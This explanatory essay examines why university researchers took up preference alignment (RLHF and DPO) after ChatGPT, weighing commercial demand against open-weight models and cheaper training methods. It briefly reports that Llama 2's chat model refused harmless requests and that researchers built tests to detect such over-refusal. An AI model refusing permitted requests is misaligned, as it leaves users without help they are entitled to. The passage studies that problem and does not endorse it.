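# Why academics took up preference alignment after ChatGPT: open models and cheap methods versus commercial demand

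## The surge in academic alignment research and two explanations of it

Preference alignment is the training of a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Most of the best-known earlier work on the technique came from company laboratories, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. University researchers took it up in 2023 and 2024, and the number of academic papers on it grew very fast. The best-known method of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Paper Espresso* (2026), an analysis of research trends, found that RLHF's share of the reinforcement learning papers it counted peaked at about a quarter by mid-2024. By early 2025 about 65% of the papers dealt with GRPO, a newer algorithm that researchers mostly use where a program can check the answer.

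There are two common explanations of this surge. One is that money drew academics to the topic, because companies had discovered that preference alignment made products people wanted. The other is that academics could not do the work until suitable models and cheaper methods became available.

### From a base model to an assistant

A language model estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next in a text, and it produces a passage by repeating that step. A base model has been trained only on this prediction task, using a very large body of mostly web text, and it tends to treat a question as the beginning of a document. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) gives an example. Lambert built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT appeared and has released many open models, so this is an insider's account. When Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B was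 given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and the governor of Florida, then drifted into an executive order, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The first part of that further training is instruction tuning. Engineers collect examples of questions with good answers and continue the next-token training on those alone, so that the model learns the question-and-answer format. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe became the standard one. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Instruction tuning pushes the model towards one given answer, token by token, but contains no information about which answers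 are worse.

RLHF adds that information, in three steps.

The first is to collect preference pairs. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person marks which is better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each one a consistent mark out of ten. Lambert (2024) reported in the Stanford lecture *Life after DPO* that training directly on absolute scores had not worked.

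The second step is to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training uses an old statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible. According to Lambert's lecture, reward models often agree with only 65% to 75% of held-out human choices.

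In the third step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Because the reward model is only an approximation, a language model that chases its score without limit will find answers that score well and read badly. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training tries to raise, on average, is

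r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave the answer before RLHF and π(y|x) is the probability it gives now. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times likelier than it was at the start costs about 0.3 reward points. A larger β, as Lambert notes, keeps the model closer to where it began.

Tuning had a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the tuned 175-billion version to the untuned one about 85% of the time. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, so the result came close to measuring product quality. The smaller model's result was also a scientific surprise, because that model was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

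### Why a chat window is not enough

All of this requires the model's weights, which are its parameters. In the third step, a researcher must read the probability the model assigns to each token, calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that probability, and then update the parameters. A chat interface returns text, and ordinarily so does an API, the channel through which a program sends queries to a company's model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, calls this black-box access and ranks it as the weakest kind. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that it is inadequate for auditors, who mainly want to inspect a model, and training a model requires more access than inspecting it.

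Cheaper methods still require access to the model itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model or reinforcement learning loop, but, as Lambert explains, it still compares the model's probabilities for the better and worse answers with those of a frozen copy. Some vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run the training themselves, so a researcher who has invented a new training objective usually cannot try it there.

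Black-box access to a model let researchers generate training examples instead of having people write them, but they still needed a model whose weights they could train. In March 2023 a Stanford group built Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA, whose weights it had, on 52,000 examples generated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available only through an API.

Training a competitive base model from scratch was hardly an option for a university. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing between November 2022 and May 2023. Many felt that academics could no longer build large systems, and one spoke of "an upper class of AI". Researchers with access to open weights could therefore run experiments that otherwise similar colleagues without them could not.

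### What "alignment" came to mean

Most papers in the surge call their subject alignment, a word with an older and broader meaning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines AI alignment as making a system's behaviour agree with human values, goals and expectations, and traces the idea to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) found that some authors used the word to mean agreement with people's wants, motives, intentions, goals or values, while others meant avoiding far-future catastrophe.

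Their explanation of how the word narrowed is practical. To collect data for an abstract aim, a researcher must write instructions for annotators and pick something measurable, and "which answer do you prefer?" is easy to measure. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of their own labelers and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general. Many later authors dropped this qualification. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited papers on value alignment and judged that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never said what they meant by values. Their sample favors that result because they found the papers by following citations to four early works, all connected with learning from human feedback. The study's readers also disagreed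 fairly often about whether a paper defined values. Even so, the 82% is consistent with the working definition of alignment that Lambert gave the Stanford students in 2024, a "general notion of training a model to mirror user desires".

Not everyone accepted the shift. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF for neural networks, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* against vaguely associating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. More recent surveys separate the senses of the word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, distinguishes preference alignment (tone and style, which vary from person to person) from value alignment and from safety alignment, which concerns refusals and resistance to attack. A paper with "alignment" in its title may be about a better loss function for ranking chatbot answers, so a rise in such papers is weak evidence that academics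 had become more worried about dangerous AI.

### The demand account and the supply account

According to the demand account, academics turned to preference alignment because companies had made it valuable. ChatGPT showed that preference training could help turn a text predictor into a product customers would use every day, and rival firms then needed the technique and people who understood it. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of industry's presence in language research, describes a "spurt of new business opportunities" that made language research critical for companies. Lambert mentions a large industry of firms that sell RLHF training as a service. On this view, doctoral students who chose the topic were preparing for a career in it, and professors who chose it could expect companies to take an interest in their results. Smart and colleagues quote a harsher version from critics,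 that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

People who hold the supply account say that academics turned to preference alignment because it had become feasible. They point to open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, and to cheaper methods. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA and its more compact variant QLoRA) trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model frozen. Another such method is DPO, which Lambert credits with having "catalyzed an entire academic movement". He thinks its greatest effect was to lower the barrier to entry. Andrew Ng, the machine learning researcher and teacher, praised DPO in a letter headed *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues made the general point that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". The supply account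 can hold even if academics could not do everything companies did. Lambert told the same Stanford audience that it had become much easier to get into alignment research, but that academics still lacked the resources, especially human data, to do RLHF as industry did it.

The demand explanation becomes unfalsifiable if "demand" covers every kind of interest ChatGPT created, because any paper written after November 2022 would then confirm it. Commercial demand here means what companies would pay for, whether by hiring, funding laboratories, buying data or adopting a method in a product. It explains an academic's choice only if that money, or a reasonable expectation of it, influenced the choice.

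ChatGPT also raised public attention to alignment, a separate factor that may lead students to take up the topic. Kirk and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that alignment had drawn "unprecedented attention in the past year" from policymakers and ordinary citizens as well as researchers.

Fashion among researchers is a separate possible cause, and it is much older than ChatGPT. People interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described a regular cycle in which a key paper appears and many others rush to apply its method to one more task. They called this "following the bandwagon" and "land grab stuff". In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 46.7% of papers in the main archive of computational linguistics cited BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The interviewees were a small and mostly North American group, but the BERT figure does not depend on them.

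Curiosity was another reason, since it was puzzling that a small model could beat one a hundred times its size, regardless of who stood to profit from it.

These motives are hard to separate because they would produce much the same growth in papers. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 papers on language models and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from other parts of computer science. Good salaries, publicity or a trend would produce such an influx, and so would cheaper tools.

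### Four questions inside the word "cause"

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Lambert asked in his lecture whether ChatGPT could exist without RLHF, and answered that RLHF "seems to be necessary, but not sufficient". The same distinction applies to the surge. There is a strong case that trainable weights were necessary for the experimental papers, for the reasons given above. ChatGPT may also have been necessary, if few people would otherwise have thought the experiments worth running.

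It is harder to test whether either cause would have been enough on its own. Would academics still have written hundreds of papers on preferences if the open models and DPO had arrived but no chatbot had succeeded? If ChatGPT had succeeded but every model had stayed behind an API, they would surely have written many papers about ChatGPT, on prompting it or testing its biases, but few that trained anything comparable. Nobody can observe either case, so the evidence has to come from periods and fields that resemble them.

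The supply account is weaker at explaining why academics used the new tools to work on preferences rather than something else. Open weights and LoRA are equally useful for building a translation system or a medical classifier, so their low cost cannot by itself explain the choice of topic. DPO is an exception because it is only a method for learning from preferences, but that leaves open why its inventors were working on preferences in the first place.

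The last question is how quickly the papers came and what kind of papers they were, which the demand account has trouble explaining. Lambert describes 2024 as a year of "never-ending variants" on DPO, and reports that a year after the first successful open DPO models, the open recipes still relied on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, in which an AI system had supplied the judgements. Companies with budgets of $100,000 to $1 million for human data did not have to work that way. One would expect people with a few graphics processors and a conference deadline to use small models and borrowed data, and to make small changes to a loss function.

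The two accounts may therefore explain different things. Commercial interest could have led academics to choose preference alignment as a topic, while cheap tools determined how many of them could study it, how soon, and by which methods. The accounts conflict only when they are used to explain the same thing, for instance when a supporter of the supply account says that the tools would have produced the surge without ChatGPT, or when a supporter of the demand account says that academics would have found a way to do the work whatever it cost.

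## The case for commercial demand

The demand account starts with the InstructGPT experiment, which OpenAI designed around its own customers. People had typed most of the prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to collect rankings for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

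The small tuned model might have beaten the full-sized GPT-3 only because GPT-3 lacked a well-written prompt. To check, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text, and the team put the winning one in front of every request. The small model still won, and the tuned 175-billion-parameter model beat the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-3 without the prompt. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. The judgements were noisy, since two labelers agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time, but the margins of error on the win rates were three or four points.

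The method also took little extra computing for a company that already owned GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day. Reinforcement learning on the 175-billion-parameter model took 60, less than 2% of that. They concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

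OpenAI compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 that it had tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of public research tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to each nearly 80% of the time. OpenAI's explanation was that researchers had favored tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. A program cannot easily mark a short story or a list of ideas, but a person can say which of two is better. Preference data was therefore useful for the work that customers wanted and academic datasets neglected.

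ChatGPT made that value obvious to everyone else. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about the period. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, recalled that a week after the release, people at EMNLP, a leading conference, were asking one another "What is there that we can work on?" Nazneen Rajani, who then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave a keynote at the conference. A few days later, a co-founder told Rajani that the company had fired some of its research team and that the rest would have to either build base models or turn them into instruction-following models similar to ChatGPT. Until then, Rajani said, the company's researchers had mostly chosen their own projects. This is direct evidence of commercial demand, although it concerns a company's employees and not university staff.

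Lambert told the Stanford students that RLHF was a key factor in ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. The lecture quoted the Llama 2 paper, which acknowledges that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field for those in the NLP [natural language processing] research community" before it proved effective and cheap.

### Demand-pull innovation

The economic idea behind the demand account is demand-pull innovation, the view that the size of a market largely determines how much people invent for it. The economist Jacob Schmookler supported it with patent statistics in the 1950s and 1960s. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, set out two premises of the argument:

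- The ability to invent is widespread and flexible, and it responds to opportunities for profit.
- A larger market attracts more invention, partly because inventions earn more there and partly because more inventive people come across its problems.

Schmookler compared up to 23 industries, including railroads, sugar and tobacco, over periods between 1936 and 1950. The more an industry invested in equipment, the more patents inventors took out on equipment for it. Differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents. He accepted that scientific knowledge mattered, since chemical and electronics firms invented more than others for each dollar of sales. But he thought firms could put that knowledge to many uses, and that demand determined which ones.

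Scherer repeated the test with patents from 443 large American corporations, covering 245 manufacturing industries. Investment accounted for 54% of the variation in equipment patents, while industries' spending on materials accounted for only 15% of the variation in patents on industrial materials. Demand clearly mattered, but much less than Schmookler's figures had suggested.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, had already criticized the wider literature. They argued that many studies defined "demand" so broadly that it included influences with little connection to what economists mean by market demand. The studies also addressed different questions, so their results did not add up to a single finding. Mowery and Rosenberg considered both demand and supply crucial and objected to focusing on only one. Chidamber and Kon (1994), in *A research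 retrospective of innovation inception and success*, examined eight key studies and still found the evidence inconclusive.

Preference alignment fits the second of Schmookler's premises well, because the potential market for chatbots was huge and many language researchers suddenly needed a new problem. It fits the first badly, because few people outside the companies could run the experiments while the companies kept the best models' weights private. The theory also concerns people who hope to sell their inventions, which most academics do not. Demand has to reach them through hiring, internships and grants, and hiring has the clearest numbers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the share of new AI doctoral graduates entering industry at 40.9% in 2011 and 70.7% in 2022.

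### Do academics follow companies?

In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) sorted nearly 11,000 papers from three major machine learning conferences, from 2015 to 2019, by author affiliation. They then searched the text for "adversarial" and "reinforcement" as markers of fashionable topics. The share of papers containing these words was 11.5 percentage points higher for industry than for academia, and academia's share trailed industry's by roughly two years.

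The method was crude because the search covered reference lists, so a paper could count merely because it cited a work with "adversarial" in the title. Two topics are also little evidence for a general rule. Ian Goodfellow invented one of them, generative adversarial networks, in 2014 as a doctoral student at a university in Montreal. Companies hire successful academics, as Hagendorff and Meding note, and this can put a company's name on a trend that started elsewhere. Profit was also not an obvious reason for the lag in reinforcement learning, whose most famous successes in those years were at board games and video games. Companies may have led in that field because they had more computers.

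The two-year figure is also hard to apply to preference alignment because the result depends on the starting date. Counting from the InstructGPT paper of March 2022 gives spring 2024, in the middle of the surge. But OpenAI researchers had already used RLHF to tune language models in 2019 and to improve summaries in 2020, and counting from those dates gives 2021 or 2022. The finding makes it plausible that academics followed industry into the topic, but it does not give a clear date for when they should have done so.

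Zhao and colleagues extracted the names of methods, datasets, tools and metrics from language research papers published between 2000 and 2022, and measured how closely the academic and industry vocabularies matched each year. The match improved over the period, fastest after 2018, when large pre-trained models such as BERT appeared. The researchers interpret this as reflecting "the pulling effect of industrial demand on the direction of academic research".

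Part of their evidence is about machine translation. They looked for the earlier industry papers most similar to academic papers from 2009 and 2014, and found mainly papers about translation. Google had launched its translation service in 2006, so a product may well have drawn academics in. However, they searched only for earlier industry papers, so they could not have found cases in which academics came first. Their citation data also shows influence in both directions, since more than half of the references in industry papers were to academic work. Their data stops in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared.

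Academics can follow companies' lead without taking their money. Hagendorff and Meding found that 15% to 20% of purely academic papers acknowledged a company, with no significant trend over the five years. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of AI papers has fallen slightly since 2020, while other researchers have engaged with those papers more. If commercial demand caused the surge, it probably didn't do so mainly through direct funding.

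### Who makes the argument

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, makes the case most clearly. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of arguments about the dangers of AI, he recalls his surprise that so few colleagues took up alignment out of curiosity. When they did become interested, he writes, "it was because of the practical utility of alignment methods". Krueger had worked on the subject when it was unpopular, and his disappointment may color his view of the newcomers' motives. He also dates the change from 2020, when GPT-3 made the problem "obvious, apparent, commercially valuable", and he is describing AI researchers in companies as well as universities.

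Other sources make broader claims about industry's power. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies that found AI research, especially in industry, concentrating on fewer tasks and methods. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey from before ChatGPT, 74% of respondents, most of them academics, thought private firms had too much influence on their field. None of these sources argues that commercial demand caused the surge in academic preference papers in 2023 and 2024. That explanation is pieced together from their broader claims.

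### Testing the predictions

If commercial demand explains academics' interest in preference alignment, that interest should begin with ChatGPT, regardless of which models are open, because ChatGPT revealed the market. We would also expect academics to work on what products need and to lose interest when companies turn to something else.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)*, a 2023 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert noted that the number of RLHF papers had "increased a lot since August", about nine months after ChatGPT's release. The delay does not refute the demand account, because research takes time and some groups had tried to reproduce RLHF earlier in the year. But new models and methods came out in the meantime, so the increase may have had other causes.

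Academics' choice of topics fits the commercial explanation better. Before ChatGPT, language researchers worked largely on tasks with a correct answer. Afterwards many of them worked on general assistants, and Lambert's history of the open models compares those models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Academics also responded to complaints about particular products. When Meta's Llama 2 chat model annoyed users by refusing harmless requests, Paul Röttger and other researchers published test questions to detect such refusals.

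The form of the research is harder to explain by commercial demand. Lambert's comparisons in 2024 suggested that PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used, produced better models than DPO when both learned from the same preference data. He summed this up as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why". A company would have paid for an explanation, but academics produced far more variations on DPO, which was easier to run.

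Academics moved on from preference alignment when companies turned to training with rewards that a program can check, but researchers who simply liked new ideas would have moved on too.

Motives other than commercial demand could also account for the other two predictions. One possible motive is media attention. The linguist Emily Bender told Quanta Magazine that she had only five workdays without contact from the media between January and June of 2023. Another is scientific interest, which would apply even if nobody could make money from the research. An AI researcher's editorial in Last Week in AI called the importance of human feedback ChatGPT's main lesson for the field. A third is fashion. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, remembered her research group deciding after 2018 that it would have to work on BERT "because that's what's trending".

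Between March and November 2022, anyone could read that a model trained with RLHF gave much better answers to customers' requests, and OpenAI was already offering such models through its API. No rush of academic papers followed. ChatGPT added little to what researchers could read about the technique but made it famous, which suggests that publicity mattered more than proven commercial value. The best reply in favor of commercial demand is that only a few companies wanted people with these skills before ChatGPT. Once rivals started competing, the job market changed and students noticed. Krueger remembers a phase in which students wanted to work on alignment and their professors called it a waste of time. Students who were thinking about jobs would behave that way, but so would students who were simply more open to a new subject.

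Commercial value can also put academics off a topic. Ehud Reiter, a professor of computer science, wrote on his blog in 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, that companies naturally concentrate on what will be "commercially profitable within the short or medium term". He argued that there was more to language research than large models and that society also needs people to investigate ideas with no early payoff. By this reasoning, Google's and OpenAI's heavy spending on chatbots gave professors a reason to work on something else. A survey of academics' reasons would be the most direct way to learn how many the money attracted and how many it put off.

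## The case for open models and cheap methods

The supply account starts from the fact that most academics could not work on chatbots in early 2023. Schmookler's theory of demand assumes that people who notice a profitable problem are able to work on it. When they released their Stanford model in March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Alpaca* that academic research on models that follow instructions had been hard because no easily accessible model came close in ability to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. A group on an academic budget needed a strong pretrained model and good training data. The Stanford group used Meta's LLaMA as the pretrained model and generated the training data with text-davinci-003, starting from 175 human-written examples. The whole project cost less than $600.

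The five student authors then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 by 90 comparisons to 89. This is weak evidence that the models were equally good, because the developers were judging their own model and tested only single requests. Still, the result made the approach look worth copying. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of the code within three weeks, and that a Stanford graduate had already published a version trained with LoRA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the professors on the project, credited much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA and called the base model "still a key bottleneck".

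Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford and a former head of research at Hugging Face, told the newspaper, "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on." His remark is good testimony that open weights determined when the work started. It also implies that several groups already wanted to do the work, which LLaMA's release does not explain.

### What made DPO easy to take up

Alpaca used only instruction tuning, and learning from preferences remained difficult. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course based on his textbook that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open code in May 2023, when DPO appeared. Most models that people called "aligned" had received only instruction tuning.

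DPO's inventors started from the quantity that RLHF tries to raise, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They showed that this problem has an exact solution. The ideal model gives each answer its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

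r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

A tuned model therefore implies a reward function, and there is no need to train a separate one. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the rewards of two answers. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, Z(x) is the same for each and cancels out. The result is

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), where s(y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

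DPO trains the language model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. If β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer twenty times more likely and the rejected one twenty times less likely, the formula gives a 65% chance that a person would prefer the first answer.

Lambert writes the core of the DPO calculation in four lines of code. In the textbook, he says that DPO uses less computing than RLHF and is easier to write from scratch and to get working on toy problems and in products. These advantages are what he means by a lower barrier to entry.

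In a January 2024 letter praising DPO, Andrew Ng wrote that people often asked him whether universities could still do leading research on language models without the computers of large technology companies. He thought the answer was "obviously yes" and gave DPO as his example, since most of its inventors were at Stanford. In his view it showed that "deep thinking with only modest computational resources can carry you far". He also mentioned that the French company Mistral had already used the method in its Mixtral model. The letter is good evidence that a university group could invent an important method, but it has less bearing on the surge, which depended on how many other groups followed.

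Lambert recalls that after direct preference optimization (DPO) was published in May 2023, researchers took months to find suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). In his account, two models released that fall, Zephyr-β from Hugging Face and Tülu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, then "opened the floodgates". An earlier method of the same kind, SLiC-HF, never caught on. Researchers therefore needed a working public model and the recipe for making it, as well as simple mathematics. Lambert has had teammates at both organizations, so he may give their releases more weight than an outsider would.

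### What researchers use weights for

Broader evidence comes from Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They picked eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and looked for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers. Of the 557 papers they reviewed, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. They identified eight kinds of use:

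| Kind of use | Share of the 258 papers | Does it require weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | 67% | Mostly |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Mostly |
| Compressing the model | 27% | Always |
| Other modifications, such as longer inputs | 16% | Always |
| Further general training on large amounts of text | 8% | Always |
| Combining models | 8% | Always |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | Always |
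| Prompting | Not counted | No |

Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, whose weights are private. In 129 of them, researchers had used the models, always by prompting and never by fine-tuning. The team had to search separately to find eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a GPT-3 model through OpenAI's API.

Miller and colleagues give the example of Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a preference method from the University of Virginia and Princeton. Its developers removed the frozen copy of the model from the calculation and tested the result on two open models against rival methods. Miller and colleagues conclude that the developers could not have done this through an API. At the time, OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer even standard DPO. It had added DPO by June 2025, but as a fixed option with a few settings.

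The sample leaves out papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract, and it favors popular models, American models and much-cited work. The team also excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so the table covers only research that needed weights and cannot show what share of all language model research needed them. The study does not count preference alignment separately from fine-tuning, although Miller and colleagues call DPO a common use and list more than a dozen named methods for learning from preferences. Most importantly, the study shows what researchers did once they had weights, but not whether they chose their topics because they had them.

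Weights also affect how much a researcher can conclude from an experiment. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify three problems with closed models:

- **Versioning.** Companies change their models and withdraw old ones. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, scores on a test of recognizing prime numbers changed by as much as 60%.
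- **Credit assignment.** A commercial chatbot may include hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced a result.
- **Information restriction.** Closed models return text, and at best the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

The last problem alone rules out DPO, which scores answers that the researcher supplies. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 (2021) that has given the probability of words chosen by the user.

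Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers should use open weights whenever they can, but they also cite surveys in which the use of closed models in research was common and in many cases growing. Many academics evidently accepted the drawbacks of closed models because they are easy to use, while running an open model can require expensive computers and expertise.

### What the supply account predicts

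If supply explains the surge, three things should be true:

- The number of papers should grow after releases of open models and cheap methods.
- The papers should concentrate on small open models and on offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers and generate no new ones during training.
- Universities should lead, because cheaper experiments help them more than they help companies.

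Timing is hard to judge at a glance, since ChatGPT, LLaMA and DPO all appeared within about six months.

There is strong evidence that academic alignment research concentrated on a few model sizes, methods and datasets. Lambert told the Stanford students in May 2024 that most alignment research had used models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and he named seven proposed variants of DPO. Experiments were "severely limited" because researchers had only three main preference datasets: one from Anthropic, Nectar from a Berkeley group, and UltraFeedback. Companies meanwhile trained on fresh answers from the current model and collected new preferences in repeated rounds. Lambert said academics had mostly done "a taste" of training on fresh answers.

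Any popular topic would probably look like this once people with small budgets took it up, so the pattern is better evidence of how academics worked than of why they chose the topic. But without the supply account, it is hard to explain why academics kept publishing small changes to the algorithm. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. A new loss function costs almost nothing to write, however, whereas human judgements are expensive. Conferences that reward new methods over new data would also have encouraged academics to publish such changes.

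The prediction about universities has mixed support. DPO came mostly from Stanford, and SimPO entirely from universities. CSET found that nearly 90% of the papers in its sample had an academic author, about half had a company author, and about 35% had both. But Miller and colleagues think the academic share is high mainly because academics are more likely to publish, and their study has no earlier period for comparison. Lambert's list of places doing open alignment work in 2024 is mostly organizations outside universities. It starts with the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit where he worked (he noted his bias), followed by Hugging Face, a few startups and some individual enthusiasts. The Berkeley group on the list worked with a company called Nexusflow. The list covers models and datasets more than papers, so universities may have led in papers while other organizations built most of what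 the papers used.

### Why preferences rather than something else

The supply account's main weakness is that the same open weights also made research possible on many other topics, as the CSET sample shows. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry problems, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks. Other researchers taught models Chinese vocabulary, college-level science or how to write reports on chest X-rays. Of the 174 papers that involved fine-tuning, 149 introduced new data, usually about a particular subject.

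Supporters of the supply account can reply that DPO and UltraFeedback made preference research easier relative to the alternatives. Researchers who wanted to improve a model's chemistry had to assemble chemistry problems and answers, while those trying to improve on DPO could download a standard model and dataset, change a few lines of code and compare the results with published scores. Academics facing a conference deadline had good reason to prefer the second project, whether or not a company would ever use it.

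This reply is convincing for late 2023 and 2024, but it does not explain why some groups were already trying to reproduce RLHF before DPO existed, when preference research was still difficult and unreliable. The Alpaca announcement suggests one reason. Taori and colleagues wrote that academic work was held back by the lack of an accessible model, and they wanted to change this because many people were using chatbots regularly, even for work, although the chatbots produced falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic language. This concern was public rather than commercial, and the terms of Alpaca's release prohibited commercial use, but the concern arose because companies had put chatbots in front of millions of people.

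A fairer test would compare preference alignment with other topics that depend on open model weights, such as compression. If papers on both grew at the same rate, open models could explain most of the growth. If preference alignment papers grew faster, the difference would need a cause specific to that topic, which could be DPO, commercial demand or the publicity around ChatGPT.

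## How low-rank fine-tuning and DPO cut the cost of an experiment

University researchers run most of their experiments on a few GPUs that their institution owns, so they can adopt a new method only if it fits on that hardware. Low-rank fine-tuning did the most to make preference alignment fit. DPO saved less memory, but it removed the slowest and least reliable parts of RLHF.

### What universities had to work with

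Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could keep four for weeks, or use 8 to 16 for days. Few could rent more, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Renting was also poor value for steady use, since an eight-GPU machine cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

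Respondents mostly had one of three GPU models, which differ in price, speed and memory:

| GPU | Price in 2024 | Memory | Memory of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (desktop) | $1,300 | 24 GB | 96 GB |
| A6000 (workstation) | $4,800 | 48 GB | 192 GB |
| A100 (data center) | $19,000 | 80 GB | 320 GB |

Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and 41% could not spread one job over several machines. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% were doctoral students, so the survey is better evidence of the usual range than of the average.

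An older survey had similar results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) collected answers in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. About a quarter of respondents worked in industry. Of all respondents, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, and 57% had failed to run an important experiment in the previous year for lack of computing power. Fifteen of the 229 people who gave a number had 86% of the GPUs reported.

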